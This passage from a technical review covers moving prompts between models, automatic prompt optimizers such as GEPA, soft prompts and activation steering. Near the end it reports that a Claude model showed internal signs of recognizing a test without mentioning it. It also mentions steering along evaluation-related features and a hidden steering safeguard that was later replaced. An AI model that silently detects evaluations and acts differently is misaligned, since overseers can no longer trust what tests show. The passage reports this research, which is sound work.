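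*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using the same questions and scoring for each. On eight models that ran without built-in reasoning, a plain prompt scored 48.27% and a step-by-step prompt 52.68%. Four elaborations of the step-by-step prompt, such as asking for a plan first, scored between 52.19% and 52.96%, too close together to rank. On four models with built-in reasoning, none of these prompts made a significant difference. Turning on built-in reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.74 points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10.

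Even the 4.41-point gain may overstate how much the sentence helps an ordinary user. The plain prompt asked for only the answer letter, which discouraged the model from writing steps. Many chatbots would have written some if the prompt had just asked the question.

One of the elaborate versions, which asked the model to think step by step "as a reliability engineer", scored 52.52%, slightly below the version without a role. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), however, reports that combining a role with step-by-step reasoning applies broadly across 20 models and seven benchmarks. The results may differ partly because the studies used different roles. ReasonLab used the same engineer role for questions on medicine and mathematics, whereas the other study included a version in which each model chose a suitable role for each benchmark.

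Extra guidance could also do harm. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that step-by-step prompts may conflict with the way a reasoning model tends to work. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested stricter guidance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, and another also told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no common sense.

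The rules fixed a weakness in GPT-4o. In one problem, Christina has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o reduced the guests to 12, then multiplied by 0.75 again and got nine bags instead of 12. With the rules, it got the right answer. The rules raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 96.36% to 94.00%. Khan attributes the loss to GPT-5 reading the problems too literally.

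The GPT-4o result is a difference of four problems out of 100, too few to rule out chance. The GPT-5 result is firmer, with a difference of about 31 problems out of 1,317. But it isn't clear which model produced it, because Khan lists the version as an October 2024 preview and OpenAI's release version of GPT-5 is dated August 2025.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define the loss from moving a prompt as a transfer gap. Suppose a prompt moves from a source model $s$ to a target model $t$. Let $S_t(p)$ be the target's score on some task with prompt $p$, and let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be the best prompts for the source and the target on that task. The gap is

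$$\Delta_{s \to t} = S_t(p_s) - S_t(p_t)$$

On the programming test HumanEval, Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.47% with its own best prompt but 68.70% with GPT-5's, a drop of 10.77 points. GPT-5 dropped only 2.44 points with Llama's best prompt, from 99.39% to 96.95%.

The best prompt found by a search may not be the best possible. Wang and colleagues later reached 79.88% on Llama by adapting GPT-4o's prompt, slightly above the supposed optimum. The gap is also measured against the winner of a search, so a prompt that nobody had fitted to any model would show a gap too. The next table is an example, since Wang and colleagues say their GPT-4o prompt can also be viewed as a default prompt. It gives the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt.

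| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o3 with GPT-4o's prompt | o3 with a prompt optimized for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.10 | 92.27 | 98.37 |
| MBPP | 79.80 | 77.92 | 80.86 |
| APPS | 12.00 | 32.67 | 36.67 |
| xCodeEval | 37.03 | 66.04 | 74.53 |
| CodeContests | 5.45 | 48.61 | 58.79 |

A company that switched to o3 and kept its old prompt would have gained 18 points on average, 6 fewer than if it had also changed the prompt. Whether the old prompt failed depends on what the company expected from the new model.

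*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether a prompt optimized for one model helps another, using 11 models on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Compared with a model's ordinary prompt, a prompt borrowed from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, so the gains didn't carry over, but the loss was small. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an optimized prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75% but gave o3 no improvement over the original prompt.

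Prompts can fail more completely when they have been cut very short. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut few-shot prompts down to the minimum that still worked for a given model. A version cut down for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five other models. Qwen 2.5 72B worked with most of the prompts cut down for other models, averaging 95.4% on those that weren't empty. A prompt this short leaves the model to infer what was left out, and another model may infer something different.

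Prompts seem to transfer more easily between models in the same family. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a system to write instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested those instructions on other Gemini models. On one reasoning task, the instructions raised the larger Pro model's score from 72.5% to 80% and the smaller Flash-Lite's from 42.5% to 47.5%. Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes tend to perform best with the same prompts, so a small model can help choose prompts for a large one.

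Wang and colleagues attribute transfer gaps to differences in training text, tokens, human feedback and chat formats. Llama 3, for example, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack. Model makers also change how their models treat instructions. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, in which the company warned that prompts optimized for other models might not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely and inferred fewer implicit rules. OpenAI advised developers to spell out what they wanted, but its prompt template still began with a role and ended with a request to think step by step. That request still made sense because GPT-4.1 had no built-in reasoning. On a reasoning model, neither the role nor the request will probably add much accuracy.

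### What migration costs in practice

Tripathi and colleagues work at Tursio, whose search software turns plain-English questions into database queries. The software passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, the model it was built for. With the same prompts, it passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. If a user asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 could leave out the command to sort the results by date. It also misread a column called TIMES_LATE, which counts late payments, as a measure of time.

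The old prompt for one step told the model to extract filters, use underscores in column names and not quote them. The new one also specified the exact output format, told the model to infer implicit columns, and covered the case with no filters. Prompts that had been a few lines long grew to a page. The first migration took a couple of months. Tursio then built a set of 110 questions from customers' workloads and a fixed routine of testing, rewriting and retesting, which cut the migration time to a couple of weeks.

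With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. That was more or less guaranteed, since the routine is to rewrite prompts until every test passes. The result shows that the known failures could be fixed, but it is weaker evidence that the model will answer questions outside the tests correctly.

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a prompt performs when it is moved to another model unchanged. Their task at Amazon was to extract attributes such as color or screen size from product listings, with 128,000 labeled examples. The task description carried over reliably, but output formats and provider-specific conventions needed changes. On five models, an automatically adapted prompt scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than the unchanged one on F1, which combines the share of extracted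 values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model found. The paper also reports larger gains, but those came from prompts that included product images, so they reflect extra information as well as adaptation.

Adapting a prompt by hand took about 60 person-days per model, while the automatic method took two days of human work. On the Nova Premier model, the experts' text prompt scored 77.38%, no better than the unchanged prompt's 77.47%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the automatic version gained 0.56 points but raised the cost of each call from 5.1 to 16.2 cents. A company could reasonably decide that such a gain isn't worth the extra cost.

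*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint ruled out two OpenAI models that couldn't reliably produce the required XML format. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until examples of correct output were added to the prompt. Several other models gave more correct answers than the old one with the old prompt, and Claude 4.5 Haiku improved by 12.8 points on Verint's own test set.

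Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools. No version was clearly better on both test sets, and one tool's version lowered correctness on public questions by 3.3 points. They conclude that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well across models". But their test sets had only 51 questions from Verint and 200 public ones, so they could easily have missed a gain as small as those at Amazon.

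### Failures that have nothing to do with the prompt

Applications often break after a model change for reasons other than the prompt. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 code changes from open-source projects that appeared to be moving away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the migrations away from models that have been shut down came after the shutdown date.

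| What goes wrong | What the developer sees | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| The old model or endpoint no longer exists | Every request returns an error | A new model name, or new code if the whole interface has gone |
| The new model rejects a setting, such as a custom temperature | Requests still fail after the rename | A change to the setting |
| The new model handles the prompt differently | Requests succeed, but some answers are worse | A change to the prompt |

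Even a dead endpoint can go unnoticed if the application hides the error. For example, one dog-breed identification program answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In a checked sample, 8% of genuine migrations had silent failures of this kind.

Only 8% of the code changes mentioned a change to the prompt, 7.5% a change to settings, and 4.5% any evaluation. Most of these developers may not have known whether the answers had got worse, because a poor answer doesn't produce an error message. The small number of prompt changes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most prompts needed no repair.

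The study also suggests that replacing a discontinued model takes more work after fine-tuning than after prompting alone. Applications that relied only on prompts needed a median of six added lines of code, while those with fine-tuned models needed 693. A prompt may need revision, but fine-tuning doesn't carry over to the new model, so the developer has to train again.

### Which instructions carry over

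Most of the evidence suggests that general instructions carry over well and only finely tuned wording is lost. Verint's old prompt held up, Amazon's task descriptions transferred, and Tursio's prompts still passed 97% to 98% of their tests. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the part that failed to transfer was the extra gain from optimization.

But some of the failures had causes other than fine wording. Tursio's prompts failed because they left out details that the old model had filled in. Khan's rules were plain, general instructions that seem to have become harmful because they corrected a fault the newer model no longer had. Verint found with the two OpenAI models that format requirements can also fail, however clearly a prompt states them.

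"Point out the user's mistakes" is a correction of this kind. The engineer added it because her model was too deferential. If the next model already corrects people readily, the same line could make it dispute true statements. Before she rewrites the line, she should run her two hundred test messages on the new model without it.

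## Letting an algorithm write the prompt

The engineer could also leave the rewriting to a program. If the program can score the replies to her test messages, it can try many wordings and keep the best one. Researchers call this prompt optimization. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give a general statement of the problem. When only the prompt may change and there are $N$ examples to learn from, it comes down to

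$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu\big(f_\theta(x_i;p),\,m_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th message, $f_\theta(x_i;p)$ is the model's reply with prompt $p$ and fixed weights $\theta$, and $m_i$ is whatever the grader needs, such as the right answer. The score $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1. The engineer wants a high average score on messages users haven't sent yet, and the $N$ examples only stand in for those.

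### Searching without gradients

Training can follow gradients because a model's weights can be changed slightly, but the words in a prompt can't. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "mistakes" to "errors", and most edits leave a right-or-wrong score unchanged, while a few make it jump. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that gradients also can't pass through components such as a search engine, which many systems include. The greedy coordinate gradient search described earlier is a partial exception, but it needs access to the model's internals.

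Most methods therefore ask a language model for new wordings and test them. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a typical loop. A program runs the current prompt on a training set and collects the wrong answers. It gives the prompt and those answers to a model, which writes several revisions. The program then scores the revisions on a separate validation set and keeps the best. After three rounds, it tests the best prompt once on a test set not used in the search. In the engineer's case, the wrong answers might show that the model lets errors pass when the user is friendly, and a revision might add "even if the user is friendly".

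### What a small search costs

A search that tests each of 20 candidate prompts on 100 examples makes 2,000 model calls, plus another 2,000 if a second model grades the replies. Writing the candidates adds little by comparison. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) lists prices for calls of about 430 to 450 input tokens. At those rates, 2,000 calls cost $0.34 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, $3.84 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $18.33 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Luna took about 21 seconds per call, so a program that made the calls one at a time would need almost 12 hours.

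Noise in the scores is often a bigger problem than money. If a prompt's true success rate is 80%, its score on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points. If all 20 candidates were equally good and their scores were independent, the best would still score about 87% by luck. In practice the effect is smaller, because the candidates are scored on the same examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. But the winner's score is still too high on average, which is another reason to test it on new messages.

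### From APE to DSPy

APE, from 2022, shows a model some examples, asks it for instructions that would produce them, and keeps the one with the best score. OPRO, from 2023, also shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Neither gives the model an explanation of why a prompt failed. ProTeGi, also from 2023, adds written criticism of the wrong answers, which the paper calls "gradients" although the method involves no calculus.

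DSPy is a framework for programs that call a language model several times. One of its optimizers runs the program on training examples and puts the successful runs into the prompt as few-shot examples. Another, MIPROv2, also generates instructions. It then chooses which combination of instructions and examples to try next based on how earlier combinations scored.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with a way of keeping several promising prompts alive. Agrawal and colleagues designed it for systems with one or more prompts. It works as follows:

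1. Split the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompts on the selection set.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts to revise.
3. Run the candidate on a few examples from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
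5. Run the new version on the same few examples. If it does better, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

The choice in step 2 doesn't simply go to the best average. Suppose the engineer has three candidates and four messages, and a 1 means that the model corrected the user's mistake:

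| Candidate (illustrative) | Polite user | Angry user | Medical claim | Late in a conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every message and better on one. A has the best score on three messages and C on one, so the next revision starts from A with probability 3/4 and from C with probability 1/4. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average score would never return to C, even though only C works late in a conversation. In a test on four benchmarks, GEPA's rule gained an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

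Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights using only the scores. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model. A run is one pass of the system through one example, including the scoring. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
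| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Keeping private details from an outside model | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
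| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's figure of "up to 35x fewer" runs than GRPO compares GRPO's 24,000 runs with the 678 GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt. GEPA's full budgets averaged 3,936 runs, still about six times fewer than GRPO's, and most of those runs only scored candidate prompts. GEPA also works on closed models. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%.

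Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, and the HotpotQA prompts suggest why. The system searches for documents twice, and the starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It didn't mention the first search. GEPA's version does, and it tells the model to look for the missing documents instead of rephrasing the question. Someone who knew the system could have written much of that by hand, so part of the gain comes from starting with an unusually bare prompt.

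### Whether optimization beats a plain prompt

Several studies from 2026 tested automatic prompt writing more skeptically. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on four tasks, with 20 training questions and about 100 candidate prompts per method. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 runs produced a prompt that scored lower than a plain one on new questions.

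But the results differed greatly between tasks. On HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the plain prompt, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. On the other three tasks, 12 of the 18 method averages were below the plain prompt's, and no method gained more than 1.1 points. HelpSteer2 required a structured evaluation in JSON, a data format. Haiku could produce one, but it wrote ordinary prose unless the prompt specified JSON.

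Zhang and colleagues suggest a quick check that costs about $5. The engineer writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts and continues only if the best one beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points on 20 new questions. The rule is based on only four tasks, and with right-or-wrong scoring, one extra correct answer adds 5 points, which is enough to pass.

Output format also explains much of one reasoning model's gain. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one GEPA run raised a DeepSeek model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. A handwritten prompt gained 2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. GEPA's prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to output only the final answer in a box, so the scoring software accepted answers it would otherwise have rejected. This formatting is useful if other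 software has to read the answers, but the higher score doesn't mean the model got better at mathematics.

Lesort and colleagues tested newer models on 559 chess puzzles, starting from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The third column of the table gives the best result from up to six optimizers, which slightly favors optimization.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Best optimized prompt (%) | Significant gain |
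|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | No |

The two strongest models in the table didn't clearly improve, but neither did the weakest. One optimizer, which adds solved examples to the prompt, cut Luna's score to 23.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that optimizers now have less to add because developers train models to do what optimizers used to discover, such as reasoning in steps. That is plausible, but the MATH-500 result shows that a capable model can still gain if its default answers don't suit the task. The gains seem to depend less on a model's strength than on whether it has an ability that the plain prompt doesn't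 bring out.

Higher puzzle scores also didn't lead to significantly better moves in short games against a chess engine. A better model helped far more than a better prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the plain instruction. But it cost 54 times as much per call as Flash Lite with the same instruction, so optimizing the prompt for the cheaper model could still make sense.

Even where optimization helps, an algorithm's elaborate parts may add little. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) compared GEPA with a simpler method, similar to APE, that writes prompts from random examples and keeps the best, without analyzing failures. On GPT-4.1 mini, both methods raised the average over GEPA's six benchmarks from 50.2% to 61.1%. The simple method used 1,761 runs and $7.70 per benchmark, while GEPA used 3,936 runs and $11.34. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, and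 the simple method did better on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. Each comparison was done only once, so the tie is approximate. The simple method still seems the better one to try first.

### Overfitting, lost instructions and prompts that are hard to read

A prompt's validation score can also greatly overstate how well it works. On IFBench, Chen's simple method tried 20 prompts on 30 validation examples. The best prompt scored 96.7% on those examples but 51.5% on the test set. Luck in the selection can't explain the whole gap, because if every prompt had a true success rate of 51.5%, the best of 20 would score about 69% on 30 examples. The validation examples were probably also easier than the test questions, or different in kind. On LiveBench-Math, a longer search raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

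When revisions are based on criticism of failures, the model writing them can also overfit by copying details of particular examples into the prompt. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*. The task was to answer questions about a table of penguins supplied with each question, but the optimized prompt contains its own penguin table and a table of giraffes. Its penguin table omits Bernard, a penguin in the paper's sample question. To prevent such copying, *HALLMARK* (2026) allowed GEPA to describe failures only in general terms.

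Prompt-writing algorithms can make a model much less accurate when they have very few examples to learn from. In *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on hard arithmetic problems fell from 62.4% to 34.0% when a reimplementation of GEPA, a prompt optimizer, was run with 30 training examples. A fixed prompt with a structured method for solving math problems scored 70.0%. The test had only 50 questions, and the reimplementation may differ from the original, so the result shows a possible risk rather than a typical effect.

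A revision can also delete instructions that were working. Davari and colleagues attribute this to methods that use only wrong answers, which don't show which sentences of the prompt produced the right ones. The search may then need many calls to recover what it deleted. They observed the problem when they moved prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. On the penguin questions, the old prompt scored 95.8% unchanged and 92.3% after 15 rounds of further optimization, a loss of about three questions out of 79.

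Their remedy, textual regularization, adds a second critic that looks at the right answers and lists the parts of the prompt to keep. They also collect several criticisms at each step and have a model summarize the points they share. With both changes, the penguin score rose to 98.0%. When a search starts from a weak prompt, the second critic works best if it is introduced in the third or fourth round, because earlier it protects text that isn't worth keeping. A full run on GPT-3.5 took between 2,622 and 11,204 calls, depending on the task.

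No study here asked people to read optimized prompts, but the prompts look hard to read. In Chen's tests, GEPA's prompts ran from 5,295 to 12,135 characters, against 1,339 to 3,009 for the simple method. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DSPy may produce a set of stored examples instead of a written instruction. One optimized prompt that Davari and colleagues print contains three requests for the "primary cause" and the sentence "Instruct the model to weigh the influence of various factors", which makes little sense as an instruction to the model itself.

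The extra length doesn't always help. On PUPA, the simple method's 742-character rule for removing private details scored higher than GEPA's 6,074-character prompt, which listed many exceptions. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for general patterns in 2,095 revisions. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, revisions that added redundant information were associated with scores 6 points lower, and revisions that told the model to monitor its reasoning with scores 6 points higher. Only these two of the 60 associations remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and neither proves that the edits caused the change. An engineer who wants to shorten a long optimized prompt therefore has little guidance beyond deleting lines and testing again.

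### What people still have to do

An optimizer automates the most repetitive work. It generates prompt variants, runs them, analyzes the failures and identifies which output format the grader accepts. A person still has to collect the examples and define the score. Amazon's automatic adaptation saved weeks of human work per model, but the company already had a large set of labeled examples.

According to Lesort and colleagues, a good scoring function can score new replies, costs little and gives clear feedback, preferably on a scale. A chess engine meets these criteria for chess moves. To score tone or deference, the engineer would probably need a judge model, whose ratings can change with the wording of its instructions.

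The search will also exploit any gap in the score, such as a count of corrected mistakes that ignores needless objections. The engineer could instead use

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of false statements corrected} + \text{share of true statements accepted}\big)$$

Objecting to everything now scores only 50%. But the formula gives a needless objection the same weight as a missed medical error, and it doesn't measure whether the reply is rude. The engineer has to decide how much each of these matters, because an algorithm can't learn that from her examples unless she has put it there. Agrawal and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the score by reversing it. GEPA then added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to a prompt that still described the task correctly, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%.

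Someone also has to check that the prompt is the problem. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a system with several steps, optimizing only the prompts can miss the bottleneck. If a search tool never returns the right document, for example, rewording the final prompt won't help much.

### Soft prompts

Gradients do work if the prompt no longer has to consist of words. A soft prompt skips the tokens and gives the first layer $k$ lists of numbers, $v_1, \dots, v_k$, directly. Training then adjusts their numbers to make the desired replies $y_i$ more probable:

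$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid v_1,\dots,v_k,\,x_i\big)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. For a model the size of GPT-3, a soft prompt of 20 vectors would have 20 × 12,288 = 245,760 trainable numbers, a tiny fraction of the number of weights. These numbers can change by small amounts, so the computer can follow the gradient instead of guessing new wordings.

This puts soft prompts between text prompts and direct changes to a model's activations. A soft prompt comes before the user's message and affects the reply only through attention, as a text prompt does, but using one requires access to the model's internals, as steering does. It also can't be used with a model whose vectors have a different length, and nobody can read it to see what instruction it contains. Soft prompts are also limited in teaching new skills, since even prefix-tuning, which is more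 powerful, couldn't get the small sorting model to sort in reverse order.

A soft prompt is also harder to adjust than steering. If it makes the assistant too blunt, the engineer can't reword it and may have to retrain it with different examples. With steering, she could lower the steering factor.

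## Steering a model by changing its internal state

Lowering the steering factor works because the factor is only a multiplier. If $h$ is an activation at some layer, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the factor, the model continues its computation with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

instead of $h$. The later layers process $h'$ as if the earlier ones had produced it.

### From example texts to a steering vector

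The most common way to find $v$ is to subtract one average from another. With many pairs of texts, this is called contrastive activation addition, or CAA. The engineer who wants her assistant to correct people could do it in four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that share a user message containing a mistake. In one text the reply corrects the mistake, and in the other it lets the mistake pass.
2. Run every text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
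3. Average the activations for each kind of reply and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Add the result, times $\alpha$, at the same layer while the model writes new replies.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) writes the third step as

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\big)$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two texts in pair $i$. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

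| Pair (illustrative) | Reply corrects the user | Reply lets it pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |

The steering vector is (3, 0). Suppose a new message produces the activation (1.5, 2.5). Adding half the steering vector gives (3, 2.5), and adding all of it gives (4.5, 2.5), which is close to the average for replies that correct the user. Subtracting half the vector gives (0, 2.5) and makes the assistant more deferential. Adding three times the vector gives (10.5, 2.5), far outside anything in the examples. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that steering this strong can damage the text.

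An older method, ActAdd, uses a single pair, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. With only the second pair above, the vector would have been (3, 1), where the 1 is specific to that pair. Other methods steer selected attention heads, or replace the average with the main direction in which the differences vary.

### Trained vectors and sparse autoencoders

A difference between averages describes how two sets of texts differ, but adding it to a model's internal state doesn't necessarily produce the desired behavior. Researchers can instead train the vector with gradients, as they would a soft prompt, until the steered model tends to write the desired replies. ReFT-r1 uses replies from a model that was given an instruction, and trains the vector to make them more likely without the instruction. RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*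 (2025), trains on preferences both for and against a concept, so developers can use the result to add or suppress it. On the larger Gemma 3 models, suppression with RePS also withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated a defense written into the prompt.

Training a steering method improves its results a lot. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists scores on AxBench, which tests whether a method can make a model bring up a given concept and uses a scale of 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 9B, an untrained method that uses a difference between averages scored 0.322, while the trained methods ReFT-r1 and RePS scored 0.630 and 0.892.

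A third source of vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are called features, and researchers try to name each one by looking at the texts on which it is active. To steer, they compare the features in texts with and without the behavior and build a vector from those that differ most. One score for choosing them, described in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), is

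$$s_i = \frac{\big|\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big|}{V_i^{+} + V_i^{-}}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ in each set of texts, and $V_i$ is its variance. A feature that averages 2 in texts with the behavior and 0.5 in texts without it, with variances of 0.5 and 0.25, scores 2. A feature that averages 4 and 1, with variances of 4 and 2, scores only 0.5 because its strength varies much more within each set, even though its averages are further apart.

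This is appealing because a person can read what the vector contains, at least when it contains one or two features. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested selections of 100 to 1,500 features at a time, probably more than anyone would read. On AxBench, sparse autoencoders scored 0.191 for Gemma 2 9B, lower than a simple difference between averages, even though the benchmark's concepts came from sparse autoencoder features.

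### What steering needs and what it offers

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which only the developer has for closed models. Anthropic mainly describes using this access to inspect its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that activation-based monitoring has become more urgent because models now do more reasoning that they don't write out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic translated the model's activations into text and found signs that it had recognized a test without mentioning it.

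Anthropic also steers its models in tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along features related to evaluations before releasing it in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to steer a model in public use. The first version of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, as thezvi quotes it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards that would limit the model's help with frontier AI development. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguards within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model.

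Steering also requires example data. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from one random sample to the next, while those computed from 200 to 500 examples pointed in almost exactly the same direction every time.

Someone then has to choose the layer and the factor. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) searched for them in two steps. It tested every layer with factors of −1 and 1, then tested the nine layers around the best one with factors from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For a model with 32 layers, the first step takes 64 runs over the validation questions and the second takes up to 72 more. Each behavior needs its own search. A factor that suits one model may be far too weak or too strong for another, because the length of activations differs between models and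 layers. Xenos and colleagues therefore set the factor as a fraction of that length, so a factor of 0.1 adds a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 50.

In return, the engineer can adjust the strength of the effect continuously, for example by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.4. To make an instruction like "Point out the user's mistakes" 20% weaker, she would have to find other words. The vector also takes up no room in the context window. But halving $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 doesn't make an assistant half as blunt, so she has to test what each setting does.

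### When steering pushes the wrong way

In the table above, all three pairs differ in nearly the same direction. If the differences had been (5, 4), (5, −4) and (−1, 0), the engineer would still have ended up with the same average vector, (3, 0). But adding that vector would move the model away from correcting the user for a message like the one in the third pair.

Braun and colleagues found that this kind of failure is common. They tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behavior. For each set, they computed a vector from 250 questions and tried it on 500 others, measuring how far the model's scores shifted toward the answer that showed the behavior. The average shift was in the right direction, but steering shifted the scores the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.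 A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the model's answer, because the answer it already favored can still score highest.

Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results, so better wording doesn't seem to solve the problem. Two measurements predicted which behaviors would respond well: how closely the individual activation differences agreed with their average, and how cleanly the activations with and without the behavior separated along the steering vector. An engineer can calculate both before steering the model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that vectors fail when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior. That explanation fits the correlations, but they come from one old model answering multiple-choice questions.

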